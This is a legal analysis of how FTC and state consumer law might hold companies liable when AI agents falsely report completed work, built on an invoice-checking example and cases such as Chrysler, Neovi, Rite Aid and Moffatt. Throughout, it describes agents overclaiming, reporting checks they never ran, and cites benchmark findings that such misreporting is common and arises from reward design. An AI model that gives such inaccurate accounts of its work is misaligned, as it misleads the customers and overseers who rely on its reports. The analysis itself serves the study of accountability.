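During the fuel shortage of 1973–74, Chrysler advertised that its small cars got better mileage than the Chevrolet Nova, citing tests by *Popular Science*. The tests supported this for cars with six-cylinder engines but not for those with V8s. Chrysler's executives and its advertising agency testified that they had meant only the six-cylinder cars, and the FTC conceded that the violation was unintentional. Judge McGowan (1977), in *Chrysler Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*, upheld the finding of deception. He wrote that an advertiser's good faith is no defence and that "intent to deceive is not a required element".

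Other federal appeals courts agree. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit set aside an FTC order against Intuit, which had advertised its TurboTax software as free although most taxpayers did not qualify for the free version. Judge Jones (2026), in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, reasoned that deceptive advertising claims are so similar to fraud that a court, not the agency, must hear them. But she accepted that the FTC does not have to produce evidence of fraudulent intent or of damage. This concession is significant because it acknowledged a difference between deceptive advertising and fraud, while her argument depended on their similarity.

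The Second Circuit had taken the same view of intent in 2006, in *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Verity Int'l, Ltd*. Syfert's page on the case also lists later decisions in which courts in Hawaii and Rhode Island applied the same three-part test to their own states' laws. A state attorney general or private plaintiff in those states could therefore also avoid arguing over whether the company lied.

The company might reply that in *Chrysler* people chose the words and misjudged how readers would take them, whereas nobody chose the agent's words. *Verity* partly answers this. The defendants charged for pornographic websites by making the charges appear on telephone bills as calls to Madagascar. The court held that the bills falsely implied that customers could not avoid paying, even if they had never used the sites or let anyone else use them. AT&T issued some of the bills, but the defendants were still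 liable for the message they had caused those bills to convey.

The defendants in *Verity* had designed the billing arrangement, however, so the case does not settle what happens when a system produces a falsehood that nobody planned. The lack of planning seems more relevant to whether the statement is the company's representation. If it is, the cases give no reason to require intent.

Chrysler's good faith did help narrow the FTC's order. McGowan struck out the two broadest parts, including a ban on misrepresenting any test or study, because the violations were unintentional, had stopped, and affected only two of fourteen advertisements. A company whose agent still overstates what it has done could not say that the violations had stopped.

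### Where knowledge matters

Getting money from a company is harder than getting an order to stop the practice. Under section 57b of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the FTC can seek redress for customers after it obtains a final cease-and-desist order, but it must then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Civil penalties, which go to the government, have their own tests. Some states, including Massachusetts (Chapter 93A) and Texas (the Deceptive Trade Practices Act), increase a private plaintiff's damages for knowing violations. Fraud claims have the most demanding test.

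| Claim or remedy | Wording of the rule on state of mind |
|---|---|
| Order to stop a deceptive practice (Section 5) | None |
| Redress for customers after an FTC order (U.S. Code, § 57b) | Conduct that "a reasonable man would have known under the circumstances was dishonest or fraudulent" |
| Civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule (U.S. Code, § 45(m)(1)(A)) | "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" |
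| Civil penalty for conduct the FTC has already condemned in another case (U.S. Code, § 45(m)(1)(B)) | "actual knowledge that such act or practice is unfair or deceptive and is unlawful" |
| Double or triple damages in Massachusetts | "willful or knowing violation" |
| Up to triple economic damages in Texas | Conduct "committed knowingly" |
| Common-law fraud, as Jones summarises it | A statement "known to be false when made or asserted without knowledge of its truth", and intended to be acted on |

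The test for redress is objective, so a company cannot avoid redress by showing that its managers never checked the agent's reports. But "dishonest or fraudulent" describes worse conduct than "misleading" does. It fits a company that kept selling an agent it had seen overstate its actions much better than one that promptly fixed a new fault.

The FTC also faces an obstacle before it reaches that test. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) points out that *Intuit* removes the first step, the agency's own order, for deceptive advertising claims. The Department of Justice (2026) decided not to appeal, partly because the ruling covers only deceptive advertising and leaves the FTC free to sue in federal court. The FTC could argue that a closing message to a paying customer is not advertising. The company would answer that a false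 statement about completed work resembles fraud even more closely than an advertisement does, which is a good answer under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning.

Civil penalties look unlikely for now. One kind requires a violation of an FTC rule, and no rule appears to cover an agent's reports of its own work. The other kind requires an earlier FTC order "other than a consent order", but the AI companies that the FTC has pursued, such as DoNotPay and Workado, settled. It also requires that the company actually knew the practice was unlawful, which would be hard to prove when no court or agency has ruled on the practice.

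In a fraud claim, the owner could rely on the words "without knowledge of its truth", because the company let its software report checks as completed without comparing those reports with the transcript. This argument would not work under the New York version of the test, which Jones also quotes, because it requires that the defendant knew the statement was false and meant to defraud.

The owner might also argue that the company knew the truth because its servers held a record of the 22 opened files. But courts usually ask whether a person knew, and an unread log is weak evidence that anyone did.

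### The reasonable-basis rule

Another FTC doctrine requires neither intent nor knowledge. Under the agency's 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Customers assume a seller has grounds for what it tells them, so an unsupported claim can be deceptive even if it turns out to be true. How much support is reasonable depends partly on the product, the harm a false claim would do and the cost of getting evidence. If a company advertises a particular level of support, as in "tests prove", it must have at least that much.

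In a case about X-11 diet tablets (reproduced on Justia), an FTC judge found that the advertisers had claimed to have a reasonable basis for concluding that substantially all users would lose a significant amount of weight. The FTC proceeded against both the tablets' promoters and a retailer, Pay'n Save, although nothing in the record indicated that the retailer knew the advertisements were false or unsubstantiated.

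The rule applies easily to a promise on the company's website, but less easily to a sentence that an agent writes for one customer. An advertiser can gather evidence once for a claim repeated to thousands of people, but nobody can research every sentence a chatbot might produce. If the rule covered a chatbot's answers on general subjects such as medieval history, no company could comply.

An agent's report of its own work is easier to support because the transcript, which is the evidence for it, already exists when the agent writes the report. The message "I checked all 40 invoices and found no duplicates" also states what support it has, much as a claim that "tests prove" something does. If the agent opened only 22 of the files, the message has less support than it claims.

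The company could instead offer evidence of how often such messages are true. If its tests showed that 999 in 1,000 completion claims were true, it would have had good grounds for letting the agent make them, although the remaining claim would still be false. A company whose agent overclaimed as often as those in OverclaimBench would have no such grounds, at least for long reviews.

In the invoice example, the owner hardly needs this rule, because the transcript proves that the message was false. The rule would be more useful where the record can't show whether a claim is true, as when an agent says it checked a proof line by line. An enforcer could then ask what grounds the company had for letting the agent make that claim, without having to prove it false.

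The FTC does not appear to have used the rule in this way against an AI company. ZwillGen recommends substantiation as a more workable standard than "accuracy", but it is discussing companies' claims about their systems. Applying that standard to a system's own statements is an argument by analogy, though a fairly modest one if limited to reports of completed work.

### Technical limit or design choice

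Whether false action reports are a limit of the technology or a choice by the company therefore matters mostly for the consequences. It could affect redress, penalties, the breadth of an order, and whether the FTC sues at all. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) notes that the draft policy statement attributes hallucinations to technological and resource limitations "rather than design decisions". Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, object that the FTC has not drawn this distinction in the past. Their organisation opposes the whole draft, but *Chrysler* supports them on this point, because an honest mistake still counted as deception in that case.

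A company that pleads technical limits has substantial arguments. It did not ask for false reports. They were a side effect of rewarding what its graders could see, since no grader sees everything, and the company has since tried to train them away. Every model in OverclaimBench produced misleading reports, so a customer could not have avoided the problem by choosing a more careful supplier. ZwillGen adds that developers must decide how readily a model should guess or admit uncertainty, because users want answers as well as accuracy. The firm calls the compromise a "necessary engineering tradeoff, not an attempt to mislead".

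The company can also distinguish between knowing how often its system misreports its actions and knowing that a particular report is false. An airline that knows it will lose some suitcases this year does not lie every time it issues a baggage receipt.

If the error rate depends on how the developer strikes this compromise, the rate is arguably at least partly the developer's choice. A developer that knows its graders can reward false claims and keeps using them has accepted a foreseeable result. It also cannot blame the OverclaimBench results on a lack of capacity, since the files fitted within each model's limits.

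This argument is still incomplete, because a developer may have had no better grader to use. An enforcer would do better to focus on the decision to release the product. Whatever caused the false reports, a company that has measured them can decide, without solving a research problem, whether to sell the agent for long reviews, whether to warn customers, and whether to print "22 of 40 invoices opened" under the message. The airline comparison fails here too, because an airline can't tell which suitcase it will lose when it prints the receipt, whereas the company's software could check the message against the transcript before the owner reads it.

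The company therefore has the stronger argument about training, and the enforcer has the stronger one about release. Even the draft statement might cover some release decisions. A product manager who removed the file count because it made the agent look unreliable would have put another objective ahead of accuracy without telling users, which is the conduct Frankfurt Kurnit says the draft targets. That would not be true of a manager who never thought of adding a file count, though a court might still ask why the manager hadn't considered it.

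The company's own documents would often show which of these happened. Steptoe advises AI companies to consider whether their records identify competing objectives and document decisions about steering a model. Minutes kept on this advice would help the company if they showed that its engineers tried several fixes, but would be very damaging if they showed that it rejected a cheap fix to protect its completion scores.

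### What a system card proves

Developers already publish some of this evidence. A system card that scores a model for false completion claims is good proof that the developer knew of the tendency by the date of the card. It does not prove that anyone knew of a particular false message, or how often the model would overclaim on a customer's own tasks. The card may still be enough for redress under section 57b, which depends on what a reasonable person would have known about the practice. It falls well short of proving the actual knowledge of illegality required for the second kind of civil penalty, because a company can know exactly how often its agent overclaims and still believe, on reasonable grounds, that selling it is legal.

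The card is also evidence against fraudulent intent, because a company that meant to deceive its customers would be unlikely to publish its own failure rates. A court setting a civil penalty must also consider the company's "degree of culpability", and openness should count in the company's favour.

But the shop owner has probably never heard of a system card. A document on the developer's website is not the prominent disclosure that the FTC's draft requires for someone reading "I checked all 40 invoices" in a different company's app. A system card might be more adequate as disclosure to a software firm that compares cards before choosing a model, provided that the card reports tests on work similar to what the firm plans to do.

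A company would be unwise to avoid testing, even though its lawyers might worry that a card could prove knowledge without providing adequate disclosure. Without tests, the company would have no reasonable basis for advertising that its agent reports its work reliably. It also could not claim ignorance very convincingly, because outside researchers have published misreporting rates for many of the leading models, and both the redress test and the penalty for breaking an FTC rule depend partly on what the company should have known under the circumstances.

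## Unfairness as a second route to liability

Suppose an AI agent falsely reports "I checked all 40 invoices," and a court decides that this was not the company's statement because nobody at the company wrote or approved it. A deception claim based on the message would fail, but an enforcer could still argue that the company had treated its customers unfairly. That claim would rest on what people at the company did, such as releasing the agent after their own tests showed that its reports were unreliable, hiding the log that would have exposed a false report, or ignoring complaints. The enforcer would not have to prove that the company had said anything false, but would have to prove that customers suffered substantial injury, that they could not reasonably have avoided it, and that benefits did not outweigh it.

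### Neovi and Rite Aid

Writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge McKeown (2010) upheld a finding of unfairness in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc*. From 2000 to 2006, the website Qchex.com let users create bank checks and send them by post or email. Users entered a bank account number, and for most of that time Qchex did little to confirm that the account was theirs. It eventually froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth over $402 million, more than half the value of all checks drawn through the site.

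Qchex argued that its users had created the checks. McKeown answered that Qchex had built and controlled the system and had notice of the high fraud rate. She added that unfairness requires neither deceit nor actual knowledge of the harm, as long as the injury was a predictable consequence of the company's actions. The Ninth Circuit (2010) soon applied this rule to InterBill, which had processed unauthorised withdrawals from people's bank accounts, and upheld $1,779,700 in restitution.

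A company that sells an agent might borrow Qchex's argument and say that the model wrote the false message. The argument would be weaker here, because the model is part of the product and no outside criminal helps cause the loss. But there was overwhelming evidence that Qchex had notice of the fraud. It had received thousands of calls about unauthorised checks, and its president testified that the company had expected fraud from the beginning. A company with a new agent and few complaints would have a much stronger defence.

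The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to the invoice example because software produced the false reports. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used a facial recognition system that sent an alert to employees' phones when it matched a customer to a suspected shoplifter. The FTC (2023) alleged that thousands of these matches were wrong. Employees followed customers, searched them or told them to leave, and in one store they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before or after launch and had no means of tracking the rate of false matches.

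The FTC accused Rite Aid of unfairness for telling employees to act on facial recognition alerts without a reasonable basis for believing them. This count did not depend on any false statement to customers. Both of Rite Aid's suppliers had disclaimed the accuracy of their software, and the FTC cited the disclaimers when it described the company's failure to test the software. A company that deploys a rented model has had a similar warning if the model's system card reports that the model has falsely claimed to complete tasks.

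Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the theory. The FTC's proposed order would ban the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and make it delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The case was also more serious than a missed duplicate, because Rite Aid's customers did not know about the system, had not chosen to rely on it, and faced public accusations of theft.

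### Substantial injury

McKeown repeated an older rule that an injury can be substantial if a practice does a "small harm to a large number of people" or creates a significant risk of concrete harm. An enforcer could therefore add up the losses of everyone who used the agent, even if no single customer lost much.

The figures in this calculation are invented. A company has 200,000 customers, and in one year 10% of them receive a false claim that a check was complete. In one in 20 of those cases, the unchecked material contains an error that costs the customer money. That leaves 1,000 customers with a loss, or 0.5% of the total. If they lose $300 each on average, the injury is:

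200,000 × 0.005 × $300 = $300,000 a year

The enforcer could add the price of the missing work. If each of the 20,000 customers who received a false claim had paid $2 for checks that never took place, that would add $40,000. *Neovi* gives some support for counting this amount, because McKeown treated people as injured by "a practice for which they did not bargain".

The least certain figure is the one in 20. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in every set of files, so OverclaimBench can't show how often ordinary files contain a costly error. If the true figure were one in 200, the losses would fall to $30,000. In most of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found in real coding sessions, the developer lost only time and trust. A company's own records of refunds and complaints would be better evidence than any benchmark, and they would not have to be exact. The trial court in *Neovi* could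 not count the fraudulent checks precisely, but it relied on the share of money drawn from accounts that Qchex later froze.

*Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), an Eleventh Circuit opinion by Judge Tjoflat, describes a dispute over whether risk is enough without a proven loss. A file-sharing program on an employee's computer at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had exposed the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the complaint for lack of proof that anyone had suffered substantial injury or was likely to. The commissioners reversed the dismissal, partly because they thought the exposure itself was likely to cause such injury. The appeals court decided the case on another ground and left this question open. The same question would arise for customers whose unopened invoices happened to contain no duplicate.

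### Whether the customer could have avoided the loss

According to McKeown, courts ask whether consumers had a free and informed choice. The shop owner chose to use the agent, but did not knowingly choose a partial check and a false report.

The owner could have avoided the loss by opening all 40 invoices. But if the law expected that, nobody who delegated a task could suffer an unavoidable injury, and delegating would save no time. It would be more reasonable to expect the owner to open five invoices at random, but that would probably miss a single duplicate and wouldn't show how many invoices the agent had opened. Choosing another agent might not have helped, since every model in OverclaimBench produced misleading reports.

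A visible transcript lets the owner reasonably avoid the harm if reading it takes much less effort than doing the task. The owner's claim would be weak if they ignored the line "22 of 40 invoices opened", but not if they left a very long log unread. If the company hides the log, the owner can only redo the work or trust the agent.

Courts may also consider whether customers could have undone the harm. Qchex argued that its victims could go to their banks. McKeown agreed with the trial court that some people probably never noticed the withdrawals, and that those who did had to spend time, effort and money getting reimbursed. The shop owner could get the second payment back from an honest supplier, but would first have to discover the duplicate after reading that there were none.

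### Benefits and cheap precautions

An agent that checks invoices quickly and cheaply is useful even if it sometimes makes mistakes, so if an enforcer challenged the sale of such agents, the benefits would probably outweigh the injury. The result could be different if the enforcer challenged only the company's decision to pass on the agent's claims that its checks were complete without comparing those claims with the log. The only benefit of that decision is what the company saved by skipping the comparison.

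*Neovi* supports the narrower approach. The trial court defined the practice as creating and delivering unverified checks, not as running an online check service. An expert for the FTC explained that large banks offered the same services more cheaply and securely. The court dismissed Qchex's response, a short declaration from one of its executives, as uncorroborated and self-serving. An AI company would need better evidence, such as measurements of what a safeguard costs and how much useful work it prevents.

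Some safeguards look inexpensive, such as passing tool errors on to the model. Sethi and colleagues found that almost all dishonest answers followed silent failures. They also propose converting silent failures into explicit ones before the model sees them, but they have not tested this. Their status line could also help. When the model wrote "FAILED", the answer that followed was honest more than 99% of the time, whereas nearly half of the answers without the line were fabricated.

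Every tool call in the study failed, so the researchers could not observe how often the status line would lead a model to report a failure when the tool had worked. These false alarms could make automation less useful, and a company could fairly object to adopting the line before someone measures them.

Comparing the agent's claim with the log is harder to object to. Software can count the opened invoices without changing how the agent works, and a customer who sees the count still gets all the agent's benefits. The company would have a stronger defence where no one can tell from the log whether a claim is true.

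### How specific an order must be

An enforcer that proved unfairness would still need an enforceable order. The FTC had ordered LabMD to maintain a data-security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but it threw out the order because it did not tell the company to stop any specific act.

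He imagined two equally qualified experts disagreeing about whether LabMD's new program was reasonable, with nothing in the order to help a judge choose between them. At the time, breaking such an order could cost a company up to $41,484 per violation, or per day if the violation continued. He suggested that a complaint limited to the unauthorised file-sharing program might have produced an enforceable order. In a post, the legal scholar Hartzog (2018) and another professor called the decision narrow and "far from crippling" for the FTC.

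An order to "take reasonable steps to ensure that the agent reports honestly" would probably have the same defect as the *LabMD* order. It would be much safer to order a company not to display a claim that the agent opened every file unless the tool log confirms it. The *Neovi* injunction similarly prohibited Qchex from creating or delivering any check without first carrying out a listed set of verification procedures.

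An order this precise leaves gaps, because an agent could comply by opening every invoice and reading only the supplier's name. The FTC could add prohibitions as it learned of other false claims, but it could not simply order the company to make its agent truthful.

Pleading unfairness might also let the FTC hear the case itself, since the *Intuit* ruling covers only deceptive advertising. But Tjoflat traced the FTC's theory against LabMD to the common law of negligence. A company could cite that link to argue that an unfairness claim belongs in court, just as a claim resembling fraud does.

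### Two objections

The unfairness test could become a general duty to sell good software. Most programs have faults, some of which cost customers money, and customers can rarely find them in advance. If a false report is unfair because the company could have prevented it cheaply, a rounding error in a spreadsheet might be unfair too.

The best reply is to limit the claim to failures that the company had measured or could easily have predicted, and that are hidden by the agent's own report. When an agent makes an ordinary error, such as misreading a date, the owner can still decide how far to trust its work, but an agent that claims to have opened invoices it skipped withholds the information the owner needs to decide. However, the statute does not limit unfairness to concealed failures, so an enforcer would have to set that limit when defining the practice, and a later enforcer could define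 it more broadly.

Tjoflat's opinion contains another possible limit, that a practice is unfair only if the standard it breaches comes from the Constitution, a statute or the common law. That requirement fits awkwardly with the statute, which treats public policy as supporting evidence. It also may not restrict much in practice, because negligence is a broad standard and the common law already has rules about carelessly giving customers false information.

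The other objection is political. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has a section headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the plan calls for the FTC to review investigations begun under previous administrations to make sure they do not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also calls for the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that unduly burden AI innovation.

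Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the FTC first acted on the plan when it set aside the Rytr order. Unfairness was one of the two theories the FTC rejected, so the current FTC is unlikely to bring a new unfairness case over an AI system's output. Its reasoning was narrower than the result, though. In its *Rytr Order*, the FTC found the burden on innovation undue because the company had not violated Section 5. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the decision as a move against theories based on speculative misuse.

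False reports are not speculative when a company has measured them in its own agent, and the plan did not amend Section 5. Still, the FTC would probably look for a false advertisement first. Atleson (2025), a former FTC attorney, presumes in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases* that straightforward cases about deceptive marketing fall outside the plan's instruction, but does not presume the same about unfairness.

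State attorneys general do not take instructions from the White House, and one whose statute covers unfair practices could bring a case even if the FTC chose not to. McKeown noted that states with laws modelled on the FTC Act commonly rely on federal authority to interpret them, so the attorney general could cite *Neovi*.

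## Which company answers for the false report

The AI system that wrote "I checked all 40 invoices" cannot be the defendant. The FTC can act against persons, partnerships and corporations, and a program is none of these. It has no money to repay the shop owner's $3,000, and nothing a court could take from it for ignoring an order. If anyone is liable for the message, it will be a company, but it can be hard to tell which one when one firm trained the model and another sold the service.

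In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw. Under that rule, an "AI agent" would not be a legal agent, though the term suggests a comparison with an employee. Courts often follow a Restatement but don't have to, and this one is much older than today's language models.

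On that view, a company is responsible for a false message its software sends, just as a grocer is responsible for a faulty scale that overstates the weight of the apples. But it isn't always obvious who is using an AI agent. A company might argue that the shop owner was the user, like someone typing sums into a calculator. That argument is weak if the company sells invoice checks and runs the agent on its own servers. It would be much stronger if the owner had downloaded a free model and built the agent at home.

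### When the developer sells the agent directly

In the simplest version of the invoice example, the developer trains the model, builds the harness and sells the finished agent to the shop owner. No other company is involved, so the developer can only argue that the sentence was nobody's statement.

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), the insurer asked for a ruling that it owed nothing on Bockhorst's car policy after someone else claimed more than $10,000 over an accident. The policy had lapsed, but the insurer's computer had reinstated it. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held the company liable for its computer's errors, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons, which treats the case as an early precedent for chatbots.

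The precedent is of limited use to the shop owner because the dispute was over whether Bockhorst had insurance, not deception, and an insurer's computer in 1972 followed rules that people had given it. Still, State Farm had not wanted its computer's output either, and the court held the company to it.

A developer that sells its agent directly also has no other company to blame, because it chose the training rewards, wrote the agent's instructions and kept the log of opened files. If a court accepts that a program's message can be a company's representation, it should easily attribute the false report to the developer.

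### When an accounting firm offers the agent under its own name

Suppose an accounting firm rents the same agent, puts its own logo on it and sells invoice checking to its clients. The shop owner pays the firm and has never heard of the developer. Because the firm did not train the model, it would like to argue that someone else is responsible for the false message.

Air Canada made a more extreme argument before the Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and paid C$1,630.36 to fly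 from Vancouver to Toronto and back. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Customers, he reasoned, had no reason to know that one part of it was accurate and another was not. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

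The same reasoning would apply easily to an agent inside the accounting firm's app, but the ruling carries little authority because it came from a small-claims tribunal and, as Business Law Today acknowledges, is not a court decision. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. An accounting firm that had tested its agent thoroughly might defeat such a claim, but the FTC could still issue an order against it under Section 5.

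It is also unclear how far *Moffatt* applies to language models. Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental development from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so it could have been a language model or a set of stored answers.

### The rule about salespeople

An older rule in American consumer law may suit the accounting firm's case better. Under the FTC Act, a company is liable for misstatements its salespeople make while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the company has told them they may do. Apparent authority is what customers reasonably believe the company has allowed, based on how it presents its salespeople.

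The rule applies even when salespeople disobey instructions. In the Second Circuit's *Standard Distributors, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1954), a company sold encyclopedias through more than 2,000 salesmen, some of whom told customers that the books were free and that they had to pay only for a supplement. The company had tried to prevent this by making each salesman sign a pledge not to say such things, sending printed reminders several times a year, and taking away bonuses when a sale was cancelled. The FTC found no sign that these efforts were insincere. The court still enforced the FTC's order against the company, because the salesmen were its authorised agents and their false statements had helped to make sales.

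The court did not require a high rate of false statements. Thirty-one witnesses described about as many cases over roughly nine years, while the company sold more than 160,000 sets. The court accepted that the number was comparatively small but thought it enough to show a pattern. The agents in OverclaimBench overclaimed at a far higher rate. The two rates measure different things, since many misled customers presumably never testified, but a company could not safely assume that a low error rate would protect it.

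A company also can't avoid liability by calling its salespeople independent. Abel Goodman sold a home-study course in reweaving, a way of mending damaged cloth, through as many as 80 salesmen whose agreements described them as independent contractors. In *Goodman v. Federal Trade Commission* (1957), the Ninth Circuit held him responsible for their claims anyway, partly because they carried credentials that presented them as his representatives. It added that courts applying a regulatory law like the FTC Act are not concerned with the refinements of common-law definitions.

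The rule on actual and apparent authority is still in use. The Ninth Circuit (2009) stated it in *FTC v. Stefanchik*, where telemarketers selling a programme told people that they could make $3,000 to $5,000 per deal in privately held mortgages by working five to ten hours a week. In December of that year, another Ninth Circuit (2009) decision applied the rule to outside call centres that sold products in other companies' names and followed those companies' scripts.

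### Whether the rule carries over to software

Read literally, the rule can't apply to software, because a program is not a legal agent. The accounting firm could try to exploit this by arguing that the program's misstatements don't bind the firm, and that nobody who could bind the firm wrote the sentence.

If that argument worked, the firm would gain an odd advantage by replacing its bookkeepers with software. It would be liable for a false report by a bookkeeper it had trained and warned, but not for the same report by a program it had never tested. *Goodman* suggests that a court would not let a common-law definition produce that result. The Restatement doesn't support that result either, because if the program is the firm's instrument, its message is more directly the firm's own act than a salesman's statement would be.

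Judge Learned Hand's explanation of the rule in *Standard Distributors* also fits software well. Hand reasoned that the principal chooses the agent for a venture in which it has an interest, so it is fair for the principal, not the customer, to bear the risk that the agent exceeds instructions. The accounting firm chose the software, earns money from it and can arrange to see its logs, while the shop owner sees only the message.

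A better argument for the firm is that the agent's message reaches a client who has already paid, whereas the salesmen's false statements persuaded people to buy. The Second Circuit mentioned this effect on buyers when it held the company liable. But the deception test also covers statements that affect what customers do after a purchase, and the firm gave the agent the job of telling clients what it has checked. The firm would have a stronger defense if the invoice agent had volunteered a false claim about something outside that job, such as the shop's pension fund.

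The firm might also prefer to compare the agent to an affiliate, an outside marketer who promotes a company's products. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) says that a company is liable for an affiliate's deception only if it actually knows about the deception and either takes part or lets it continue when it could stop it. An accounting firm that had received no complaints could then say it didn't know. This comparison seems weaker than the one with a salesperson, because an affiliate runs its own business, while the agent works in the firm's app, under the firm's name, on documents clients entrusted to the firm.

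A dispute in North Carolina could soon test similar arguments. Laura Mack, the tenant whose landlord's AI assistant agreed to late payment, owed $4,000 in rent. Landymore reports that the apartment complex told residents in December 2025 that the assistant, Olivia, could handle questions about rent and maintenance. Olivia's emails to Mack did not disclose that an AI had written them and ended "Best regards, Colony Townhome Apartments". If a leasing clerk had sent these emails, the announcement and the signature would be good evidence of apparent authority. A leasing agent reportedly told Mack that Olivia had granted the extension by mistake.

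The court may decide Mack's case on other grounds, such as the terms of the lease. But if it holds that the landlord must honour Olivia's promise, an accounting firm would find it harder to disown a report that its agent sent in the firm's name. Jim Burgin, a state senator, has proposed a law requiring businesses to tell people when they are communicating with an AI. The law would not decide who is responsible for what the AI writes, and Burgin told the local broadcaster WRAL that notification and liability are separate matters.

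### The developer behind the accounting firm

If the accounting firm is liable, the developer may be too, even though it never dealt with the shop owner. The FTC's "means and instrumentalities" doctrine covers companies that give others the means to deceive. Ferguson traces the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, which sold clothing falsely labelled as wool. Winsted said it had deceived nobody, since the shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false. The Court held Winsted responsible because it had given those shops the means to defraud their customers.

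The FTC tried to apply the doctrine to generative AI in the Rytr case. Its *Complaint* described a tool that turned a few words into a detailed customer review. When a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool produced a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less. One subscriber generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another generated more than 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. The FTC alleged the tool had little or no legitimate use.

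The FTC's complaint against Rytr did not identify any review that a user had posted. Ferguson objected that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and word processors, because people can use those to write fake reviews too. He argued that when a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, the FTC must show that the supplier knew or had reason to know that its customer would use the product to violate Section 5. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, added that the defendant must itself have made a misrepresentation. She argued that the drafts were not Rytr's misrepresentations, because users chose the tone and decided whether to revise or post them.

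In December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives three situations in which the doctrine may apply:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use to deceive consumers.
- A supplier provides a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
- A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

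The FTC concluded that Rytr fit none of these. Rytr had not created any deceptive marketing material, its tool could draft honest reviews, and the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known of any illegal use. The FTC also rejected the unfairness claim because the complaint had not adequately alleged that consumers were likely to be harmed, or that any harm outweighed the tool's benefits.

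JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC "Means and Instrumentalities" Liability* suggests that marketers can now cite the decision against broad uses of the doctrine. The developer of an invoice agent would do so, because its product has obvious honest uses and so is not inherently deceptive.

An enforcer's best argument would rest on what the developer knew. Suppose the developer's own tests show that the agent often overclaims on long reviews, and the developer knows that the accounting firm sells long reviews and forwards the agent's closing messages without checking them. The developer then has reason to know that some of the firm's clients will be misled. Section 5 does not require intent, so the firm could be violating it unknowingly while using a product the developer supplied for this work.

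The facts are also better for the enforcer than in Rytr, because the agent's false message reaches the shop owner without anyone deciding to deceive.

The argument is still a stretch. Ferguson's main example of the knowledge requirement is *Waltham Watch*, in which a clockmaker knew that a company licensed to use its trademark was deceiving buyers and did nothing. Knowing that a particular customer is committing fraud is very different from knowing that a product fails at a certain rate when customers use it honestly. A court might decide that only the first kind of knowledge meets the requirement. The developer could also point out that the accounting firm was free to compare each message with the log.

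The developer's position would improve further if the firm had caused the problem, for instance by telling the agent to always report a task as complete. The developer's position would be worse if it had hidden the logs from the firm.

An enforcer could avoid the doctrine by arguing that the developer deceived the accounting firm. Small businesses can be consumers under Section 5, and the firm paid for an agent whose reports it believed. If the developer had advertised those reports as reliable, this would be an ordinary advertising case. With an unfairness claim, as in *Neovi*, the enforcer also would not need to show that the developer had made any statement to the shop owner.

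### When one agent repeats another's false report

In a longer chain, the accounting firm's agent sends the 40 invoices to a specialist agent that another company sells. The specialist opens 22 and reports that it has checked all 40. The firm's agent then tells the shop owner, "All 40 invoices have been checked." The firm's agent's transcript contains the specialist's report and nothing that contradicts it.

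The shop owner's claim against the firm is much the same as before. The firm's service still made a false statement under the firm's name, and ignorance is no defence to a deception claim. The statement misleads a client whether the firm's software invented it or copied it. The firm also chose to rely on a report it had not verified.

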